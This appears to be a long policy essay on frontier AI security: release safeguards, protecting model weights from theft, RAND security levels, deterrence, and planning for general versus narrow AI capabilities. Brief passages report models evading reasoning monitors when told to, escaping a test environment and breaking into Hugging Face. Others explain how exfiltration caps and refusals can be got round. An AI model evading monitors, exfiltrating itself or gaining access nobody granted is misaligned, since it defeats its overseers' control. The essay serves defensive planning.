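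OpenAI tested for the Critical level in biology with four prediction tasks based on experimental data, most of it unpublished. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On one, predicting how well variants of a harmless virus assemble, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 and was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The thresholds rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI calls them preliminary.

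In AI research, Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold for High. It solved 78% of a set of real problems from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days. The same week, OpenAI's president told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI. The safeguards followed from Astra's cyber rating and did not depend on whether he was right.

### GPT-6 Astra: the limits on release

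OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. Most users can't use its full hacking ability. The first barrier is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around such training), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusal training isn't enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

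OpenAI therefore added more barriers. A fast program flags conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower, more thorough model then checks the flagged ones and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that look risky and may suspend them. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks that would defeat all these barriers and found none that met the criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found some new jailbreaks in its own searches and added defences against them, but it expects that more exist.

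Another monitor checks whether the model is exceeding its user's instructions, and can pause the task. It runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step first, so harm can occur before it reacts. It also relies partly on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to try.

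Defenders need some of the abilities that OpenAI blocks, because the surest way to show that a flaw is dangerous is to exploit it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have the most advanced features at first. Verified organisations and individuals could later apply for a programme called Daybreak Blue. The share of tasks that Astra completes depends heavily on which kind of account is asking:

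| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write a working demonstration of a flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even Daybreak Blue has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests under it. But a criminal who took over a trusted account would still gain a lot, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. For ordinary users, OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

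None of these barriers would stop someone who stole a copy of the weights, because they could run the model without the monitors and train away its refusals. OpenAI says its protections include encryption, access controls and limits on outgoing data, but it keeps the details and the full version of its safeguards report private. An internal advisory group reviewed that report before the company's leadership decided the protections were sufficient. Outsiders tested parts of the system, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and approved its own response.

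## How well must a model be protected against theft?

A thief who copied Astra's weights would escape OpenAI's monitors, and removing the model's refusals might take very little training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the refusal training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A stolen copy would keep its abilities, and OpenAI could not recall or correct it.

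### Why the weights are the asset

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, while running a leading model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would still need chips and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

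Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most employees who use the model never need to read them. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public websites. Even so, RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably by early 2024, citing leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral.

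### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and described 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking a password to a military takeover of the building. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and gave each class a matching security level (SL). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the classes.

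| Level | Attacker it should stop | People, time and budget | Main measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, login with a second factor, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by two people, staff screening |
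| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate machines for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, verified hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret information |

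The most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. A leading AI company should therefore expect to be the target of SL4 operations. Whether it also faces an SL5 operation depends on how badly a state wants its model.

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do, but daily work already changes at SL3, where even trusted researchers can no longer read the weights directly. They can use an interface that the security team has approved, run their own code on a machine that lets out very little data, or work in a sealed room with no network. Interfaces need careful review before approval, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly running a harmless-looking program that reads one weight at a time.

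RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each layer, and the chances were independent, one attempt in 100 would get through two layers and one in 10,000 would get through four. A single administrator's account that could switch off all four layers would undo this gain, as would a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server.

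RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It expected some measures to take years and to need help from national security agencies, so it advised companies in a hurry to start on the slow measures before finishing the lower levels.

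### Progress since 2024

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, later proposed a government programme to speed this up. His paper, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, said that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined state. He suggested building small pilot sites first, which would run finished models but not train new ones, and then full data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

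The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since begun to write the specifications. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A developer that had prepared could then switch to SL5 within six months.

Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models happens on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the few systems that must read them. Only code that has passed tests and carries a valid digital signature may run there. Data arrives encrypted, and the AI chip decrypts it internally, so an intruder who controls the surrounding computer can't read it.

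Chips now on sale do not fully support this design. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. The draft is best read as a list of what developers must order or invent early, because chips take years to design.

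Companies can't provide all of this protection by themselves. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects. The respondents ranked a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important, ahead of every technical measure. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from several of the other recommendations, but it doesn't sell deterrence.

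It is hard to tell which level any developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI in 2025, the speaker noted that the laboratories' levels were not public. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum summary, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3 and suggests that reaching SL5 could take five years of research. This is weak evidence because outsiders can't inspect the laboratories' defences.

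Developers disclose some of their security aims. The ASL-3 standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. By that description, it falls a little short of RAND's SL3, which covers a disgruntled senior researcher. OpenAI lists the kinds of protection it uses for Astra but doesn't claim that they meet a RAND level.

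### What companies and laws ask for

Google DeepMind matches security levels to model capabilities most directly. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its recommended levels as the minimum for the whole field. Nevo criticised an early version of the framework for recommending only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties, because SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. The company raised this standard in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary, the new "Security Level 2+" adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

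Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two of its thresholds, but does not promise to reach it alone. Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, nor California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, names a RAND level.

| Source | What triggers the request | Protection requested | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
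| Google DeepMind | Dangerous help with weapons, cyberattack or manipulation | SL2+ | Company policy |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Large speedup of AI research; full automation of it | SL3; SL4 | Company policy |
| Anthropic | Help for people with basic training to make known biological or chemical weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Recommendation that the company expects to meet |
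| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons; automated AI research | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | A goal that names the attackers, including insiders and outside non-state groups; encryption, access limits and independent tests | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, from a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published account of how the developer secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

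The companies ask for stronger protection for models that can automate AI research than for models that enable most kinds of misuse, probably because of who would gain from a theft. A powerful state already employs weapons experts and hackers, so a model that helps novices would add little to its abilities, but one that automates AI research could help it overtake its rivals. This argument assumes that the state keeps its copy to itself. A second theft or a deliberate leak could pass the model to criminals.

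SB 53 instead lets developers choose their own protection and then holds them to what they published. A company with a modest plan could comply more easily than one that failed to carry out an ambitious plan. The EU code requires more, since a company has to name the attackers it is defending against and show that its measures are adequate. But two companies with equally dangerous models could still set different security goals.

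Anthropic's recommendation became more pressing in November 2026, when the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. If existing models count, Anthropic would need roughly SL4 security now to follow its own advice to the industry. It says it plans to fund ambitious security research, but it has not announced that it has reached that level.

### A limit on outgoing data

The size of a model's weights gives defenders an unusual advantage, because limiting outgoing traffic can make theft slow. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte (a million megabytes) and the developer caps all traffic leaving the protected machines at 1 megabyte a second. A thief who used the whole allowance would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to send out a full copy. The developer would have that long to detect the unusual traffic and cut it off. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version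 of this control with ASL-3.

However, a thief may not need a full copy. RAND warns that a model can still work well if each weight is rounded to 4 bits, a quarter of the usual 16. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a fraction of them might be enough to be dangerous. The table shows the effect, along with a much stricter cap of 5% of the weights' size per year, which RAND gives as an example for SL4.

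| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1,000 gigabytes | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 gigabytes | 17 hours | 15 months |

The looser cap therefore depends on quick detection. A careful thief could hide the theft in ordinary traffic by using a tenth of the allowance, and the full copy would then take 116 days. According to RAND, most advanced intruders go unnoticed for years, which is much longer than that. The stricter cap gives real protection even if nobody notices the theft, provided that hardware enforces it, because an intruder could change a limit set in software.

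But for a one-terabyte model, the stricter cap allows only about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 fragments of text, enough to serve fewer than ten people at normal chatbot speeds. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work.

Both sides may be right about different uses. A public chatbot has to send out a lot of text, while a model that does research inside the company can do most of its work within the enclave and release only the results. Thiergart and colleagues design mainly for internal research. They suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model outside carry it out.

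Even a strict cap leaves several kinds of theft and misuse open:

- An employee can carry out a storage drive. The SL5 draft itself moves large files between sites on encrypted drives, so guards have to control those as well.
- An intruder can use the model where it is and send out only the result. Working attack code may take up a few kilobytes.
- A customer can collect many answers through the ordinary service and train another model to imitate them, which researchers call distillation.
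- A spy can steal the methods behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation can give away a valuable technique. Better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a few of them could save a rival years.
- A small model can slip through. At 1 megabyte a second, 20 gigabytes would leave in under six hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the cap works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

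The cap applies to a model that tries to copy itself out, since all bytes count regardless of the sender. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, this seems a practical reason to have a cap.

### Do open models make theft unimportant?

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about three months on average. Expensive protection against theft may seem pointless if everyone will soon have a similar model for free.

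RAND says there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its weights are public, and the EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available to download. It would make little sense to keep an older model that meets either condition in an SL4 facility.

Protecting the newest models from theft for even a few months can help, because defenders can use that time to fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and its developer gives the software's makers early access. If they fix half of the remaining flaws each month, 125 will be left when an equally able open model appears three months later. A thief who stole the model on the first day could have exploited all 1,000.

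The lead may also be longer than it looks, because it is usually measured from a model's release. If a developer tests a model for three months before release and an open equivalent appears three months after release, a theft at the end of training deprives defenders of a six-month lead.

The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders work. Many organisations install fixes late or never. RAND describes a breach at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. Preparing for a new pathogen also takes longer than a few months, since defenders have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. In AI research, a thief could use the stolen model to build a better one during the delay, and so would keep some advantage even after an equivalent open model was released.

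The gap also varies by ability, which an average doesn't show. An open model may match the leading model at programming but remain far behind in biology, especially if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. A planner should therefore check whether an open model already has the ability that makes the closed one worth stealing.

The short gap also makes it risky to delay preparation. The SL5 Task Force allows six months to switch to full protection, even with the advance work done. If a developer began the switch only after its new model proved dangerous, an open model might catch up before the switch was complete. The developer's model would then have been exposed during the months when theft mattered most.

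## Should a security plan rest on general labels or on single capabilities?

Developers can make a safeguard depend on a test result. But a government rewriting its defence strategy, or a company that needs years to build a secure data centre, has to start before there is anything to test. Some planners therefore prepare for general AI or superintelligence as a whole. Others prepare for particular abilities, such as hacking, and think the broad labels hinder planning.

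### Planning around general AI

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND drew up a well-known list of five problems AGI could cause for national security, each of which comes from a different property of AGI. Mitre presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He first asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

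| Problem | Example | Property behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A first cyberattack leaves the enemy unable to strike back | Very high performance in one military field, arriving suddenly |
| Systemic shifts | Finding the enemy becomes easier than hiding, or large numbers beat precision | Usefulness across many kinds of work, once whole armed forces adopt it |
| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" explains the steps to a dangerous weapon | Expert knowledge, and the ability to teach it |
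| Artificial entities | A system breaks out of its confinement and resists shutdown | Autonomy |
| Instability | A state attacks first because it misjudges how close its rival is | What governments believe about AGI |

Only systemic shifts clearly require an AI with broad capabilities. A program that only finds software flaws could be a wonder weapon, and a model that only teaches virology could be a malicious mentor. Instability can arise even if AGI doesn't exist, because governments act on what they believe about it.

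The better argument for planning around AGI as a whole is that the problems it poses affect each other. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), an account of a talk by Mitre, reports his warning that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, if a government rushed to build a wonder weapon first, it could frighten its rival into attacking and would have less time to check that the system obeys its operators. Separate plans for hacking, biology and autonomy could miss these interactions, even if each plan looked sensible.

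The US Congress also used the broad label in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's tasks include forecasting technologies that might lead to AGI, studying how adversaries might use them, and drafting policy for systems more advanced than existing ones. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. A broad label suits this work because armed forces buy equipment to use for decades and can't know which abilities will matter over that time.

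But the committee will have to settle on a definition early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 war games in which players' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a whole strategy around the most powerful kind of system. Dan Hendrycks also led the ten-domain definition of AGI, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

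1. Suppose a state races to build a superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger.
2. If it keeps control, it may develop weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy.
3. Its rivals' survival is at risk either way, so they will sabotage the project before it succeeds.
4. The state can't reliably prevent this. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.
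5. A state that understands all this will not try.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to strike first. A state could escalate in steps, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often. It could then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, then physical attacks on data centres, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

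The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a visible attack, whereas MAIM requires rivals to recognise a dangerous AI project while it is still in development. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that rivals could miss a real breakthrough or mistake an ordinary project for one.

Mistakes of the second kind could be common. Suppose a state watches 20 large projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. Its spies recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly raise the alarm over an ordinary project 10% of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. Even insiders may find the evidence ambiguous, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

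Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy. They write that a single unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would be enough to spy on most companies. States could also demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues speculate that an AI inspector could read a project's code on site and protect trade secrets by reporting only whether the facility was building a forbidden kind of model.

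"Superintelligence" is a poor sign for inspectors to look for, because by the time they could identify one it would be too late to stop it. A more usable sign is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems carrying out AI research entirely by themselves. An inspector could check whether people still choose the experiments. So even a strategy named after superintelligence seems to need a single capability as its trigger.

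MAIM also depends on a credible threat. A nuclear-armed state may doubt that anyone would bomb its data centres, since doing so could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can do a lot of damage with cyberattacks, at much less risk, and that a state whose survival was at stake would go further. They want each side to explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

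This reply is only partly convincing, because the most credible threats are also the weakest. Covert sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. A state can display its missiles, but if it reveals how it got into a rival's network, the rival will fix the vulnerability. MAIM therefore looks more likely to slow a race than to prevent one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope that states will use the time to agree on ways to verify each other's projects.

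MAIM works only while rivals can spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects, so Hendrycks and colleagues favour agreements not to fortify large data centres, much as a 1972 treaty limited defences against missiles. They also want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists and small hostile states. RAND's SL3 fits both aims, but SL5 would also shut out the spies and saboteurs that MAIM relies on, so a government that wants MAIM to work would have to think hard before helping its companies reach SL5.

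### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear comparison altogether in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Anyone could tell when the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and the bomb's effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would have neither a clear point of success nor immediate effects.

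The argument against a visible threshold for AGI is that no kind of definition would let people tell when a system had crossed it. If AGI means outperforming people at most valuable work, nobody can check until businesses have adopted the system widely. If AGI means thinking as people do, researchers have to rely on indirect tests such as Turing's, which machines can pass without thinking like people. If AGI means a score on a benchmark, companies will train for the benchmark. Mitre and Predd concede part of this point in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, where they call the threshold "potentially unknowable".

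Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects to come slowly, because companies have to develop useful products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. This took decades with electricity and computing. They conclude that an announcement of AGI gives policymakers nothing to act on. The release of Astra supports this conclusion, since OpenAI changed none of its precautions in response to its president's remark about AGI.

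The argument about slow adoption is much stronger for the economy than for security, though. A hospital may need years to introduce AI on its wards, but a gang that wants to hack the hospital needs only a model and a harness, not a regulator's approval. Slow adoption could even make the danger worse if the hospital's defenders are slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay.

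They also distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves the tasks it is given, from its power, or how much it can change in the world. Its power depends on what people connect it to. They argue that people can keep AI as a tool by limiting its power, however capable it becomes. This is good advice for planners, because permissions are easier to inspect than intelligence. But limiting power works less well against hacking, which is partly the ability to gain permissions that nobody granted, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

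Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, and they recommend early warning systems for it. They add that the AGI label wouldn't help, because a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about nuclear weapons, but both groups would watch for the automation of AI research.

### Dangerous tools that are narrow

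Biological AI tools are specialised programs that, for example, suggest new proteins or predict how a virus may change. They speed up medical research, but some could also help someone who wanted to cause harm. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an index of these risks. Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories and assessed 57 of the most advanced more closely. They considered what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

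RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be examined case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source, so their developers cannot recall them.

None of these tools is close to general AI, so a plan that began with general AI would miss them. Rules based on training compute would also miss many of them, because modest computers and public data are often enough to build one. The 1,131 tools come from 76 countries, which makes common rules hard to agree on. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) summarises the International AI Safety Report, which found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

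The Red ratings measure potential for misuse, and they don't establish that anybody could cause a disaster with one of these tools. The user still needs expertise and has to turn the design into a physical object. Mitre told the senators that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it. Restrictions can also hold back useful research. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a biological model that in 2025 proposed a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which revealed a promising route to treatment.

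### Removing one ability from a general model

If a dangerous ability can exist by itself in a narrow tool, a developer might hope to remove it from a general model and leave the rest alone. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model whose weights it published in November 2026. It aimed to limit the ability itself rather than rely on refusals, which anyone can remove from a downloaded model.

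The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material about hacking from the model's ordinary training data and from the simulated tasks on which it practised, but kept the general programming skills. In an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

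The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which scored 33% according to The Next Web. The score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Either its filters missed a lot of relevant material, or a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking without being taught to hack, and probably both are true.

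Moonshot's stated goal was to avoid releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that goal and still give attackers far more capability than the previous open-weight model did. The goal also becomes easier to meet as other companies' closed models improve, because they move the frontier.

Governments face a similar difficulty when they write rules about one ability. In October 2026, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools that use AI to find security flaws. Such a rule is fairly clear for a specialised product, but much less clear for a general model that became good at finding flaws because it is good at programming.

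### Do dangerous abilities arrive together?

The choice between planning around general labels and planning around single capabilities depends largely on whether dangerous abilities arrive separately or together. If they arrive separately, a planner can watch for each one and respond to it. If they all emerge as AI systems become more general and autonomous, a planner who waits for each test result may have to deal with several dangers in the same few months.

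Hacking gives the best evidence that abilities arrive together. An earlier model, Kimi K3, attacked networks better than previous open models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes much of this to reliability over long sessions. The model kept track of its progress, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered when an approach failed, all skills that an accountant's assistant would also need. Irregular also reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks. Astra averaged 59% in September 2026, by which time models had also improved at other kinds of long tasks.

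General models can also make narrow tools more dangerous. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents built on general language models. The agents could choose biological tools and begin to operate them, which could help people who lack the expertise to do so. The result is early, and Lee and colleagues still want tests of whether agents can use the tools to design anything. But it weakens the assumption that a tool is safe because it is hard to use. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center likewise traces the risk to a combination of general models, biological data and manufacturing.

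But dangerous abilities have not all reached the critical level at once, as Astra's three different ratings show. Krakauer's analysis also suggested that models' scores on different benchmarks had become less closely linked, though it relied on very few models. Some abilities need things that general progress doesn't supply. A model can practise hacking millions of times on a computer, but it needs data from a laboratory to learn what happens in one.

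The evidence best supports a plan that considers both general ability and single capabilities. Dangerous abilities depend on shared general skills, such as programming, using tools and persisting with a long task, and tend to improve as those skills do. But they reach dangerous levels at different times because each also has its own requirements. A planner should therefore repeat every test for dangerous abilities whenever general ability jumps, and use the results to choose safeguards.

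Sarma and colleagues suggest general triggers. For example, they would revise plans that assume slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. If METR's time horizon for the best public models keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will grow from 27 hours to 80 hours, or two 40-hour work weeks, around May 2027.

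They warn against making such triggers automatic, because policy hardly changed when AI passed earlier milestones that had once seemed remarkable. The companies' if-then rules worked better, at least in the case of Astra, when OpenAI tightened its controls soon after the first warning. This may be because OpenAI had chosen its response beforehand and controlled the model.

### Five countermeasures under each answer

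The timing of a countermeasure matters as well as its target. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; people then use it widely; and it then changes the economy, the labour market or the balance of power. Governments can base job policy on the last stage, when they can see the effects, though they need to prepare the programmes earlier. Security planning has to begin at the first stage, because a model that could help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone can buy it. The table applies the stages to five countermeasures.

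| Countermeasure | If abilities arrive separately | If they arrive together | When it must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Restrict the dangerous function | Check users and limit long, unsupervised work | Before wide use |
| Weight protection | Guard the models that have the ability | Guard every leading model from early in training | Before the capability exists |
| Monitoring | Look for known dangerous topics | Look for unusual behaviour of any kind | Before the capability exists |
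| Hardening of outside targets | Start where the next ability will do harm | Work on several fields at once | Before wide use or theft |
| Slowing development | Leave out data or stop one project | Delay large training runs generally | Before the capability exists |

Access limits work best when few honest users need the dangerous function. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a framework for biological tools in which developers rate the risk, offer several tiers of access and check that applicants are legitimate. OpenAI does something similar for hacking with Daybreak Blue. If hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill, as the Kimi result suggests, attackers may get much of what they want through requests that look innocent. The developer would then have to restrict all long, unsupervised work, which would inconvenience many more honest customers. Neither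 approach can restrict open-source tools that people have already downloaded.

Strong weight protection is expensive, so a company would like to reserve it for models that have proved dangerous. That is safe only if tests can detect danger early enough. If several abilities might appear during a single training run, the protection must be in place from the start of the run. Protection helps only until open models catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

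The gap between models can be wide while it lasts. The US government's testing body, CAISI, and its British counterpart had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in which a full attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

Monitoring for a single ability is fairly simple, because a filter can look for conversations about viruses or malicious code. A general agent may do harm in a way that nobody listed, so monitoring also has to detect attempts to gain access or avoid supervision. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI inside companies the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. Companies may not want to share that number, because it could help competitors or attract regulators. Developers also cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's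 computer.

Hardening depends least on the answer to the arrival question. Repairing a flaw stops an attack whether the attacker used a stolen model, a free one or no AI at all. But the work is specific to each harm, so a hospital that secures its network is no better prepared for an epidemic. In 2026, test results supported starting with networks, because the leading model had reached OpenAI's Critical level in hacking but not in biology. This order would be a mistake if a model reached that level in biology within months, because vaccines and public health systems take longer to prepare than software repairs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine strategies against AI-enabled biological weapons, and notes that they require work from governments, scientists and public health agencies as well as technology companies.

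Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that hardening can succeed by itself. Some power and water systems go without repairs for years because they can't stop running or because the software's maker has closed. An attacker needs only one remaining flaw. This is a good reason to start hardening early and combine it with other measures. AI can help with hardening, and Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

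Slowing development can have few drawbacks if a developer only has to drop one kind of data or cancel one project. Moonshot's result shows the limit of that approach, since most of the improvement in hacking happened anyway. Preventing that improvement would probably mean slowing general training, which would also delay medicines and better defences. Sarma and colleagues point out that such losses are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never made. A pause based on training compute would also not cover most narrow biological tools.

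Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and no state could verify that its rivals had stopped. They rely instead on the threat of sabotage, which brings problems of visibility and credibility.

How much a delay helps defenders depends on how much they fix during it. Suppose a water company replaces 2% of its outdated control systems each month. A six-month delay would let it replace another 12%, which is worthwhile but could still leave most of its systems exposed when the model arrived. Replacing systems twice as fast during those six months would protect as many more as a second six-month delay, without holding back research any further.
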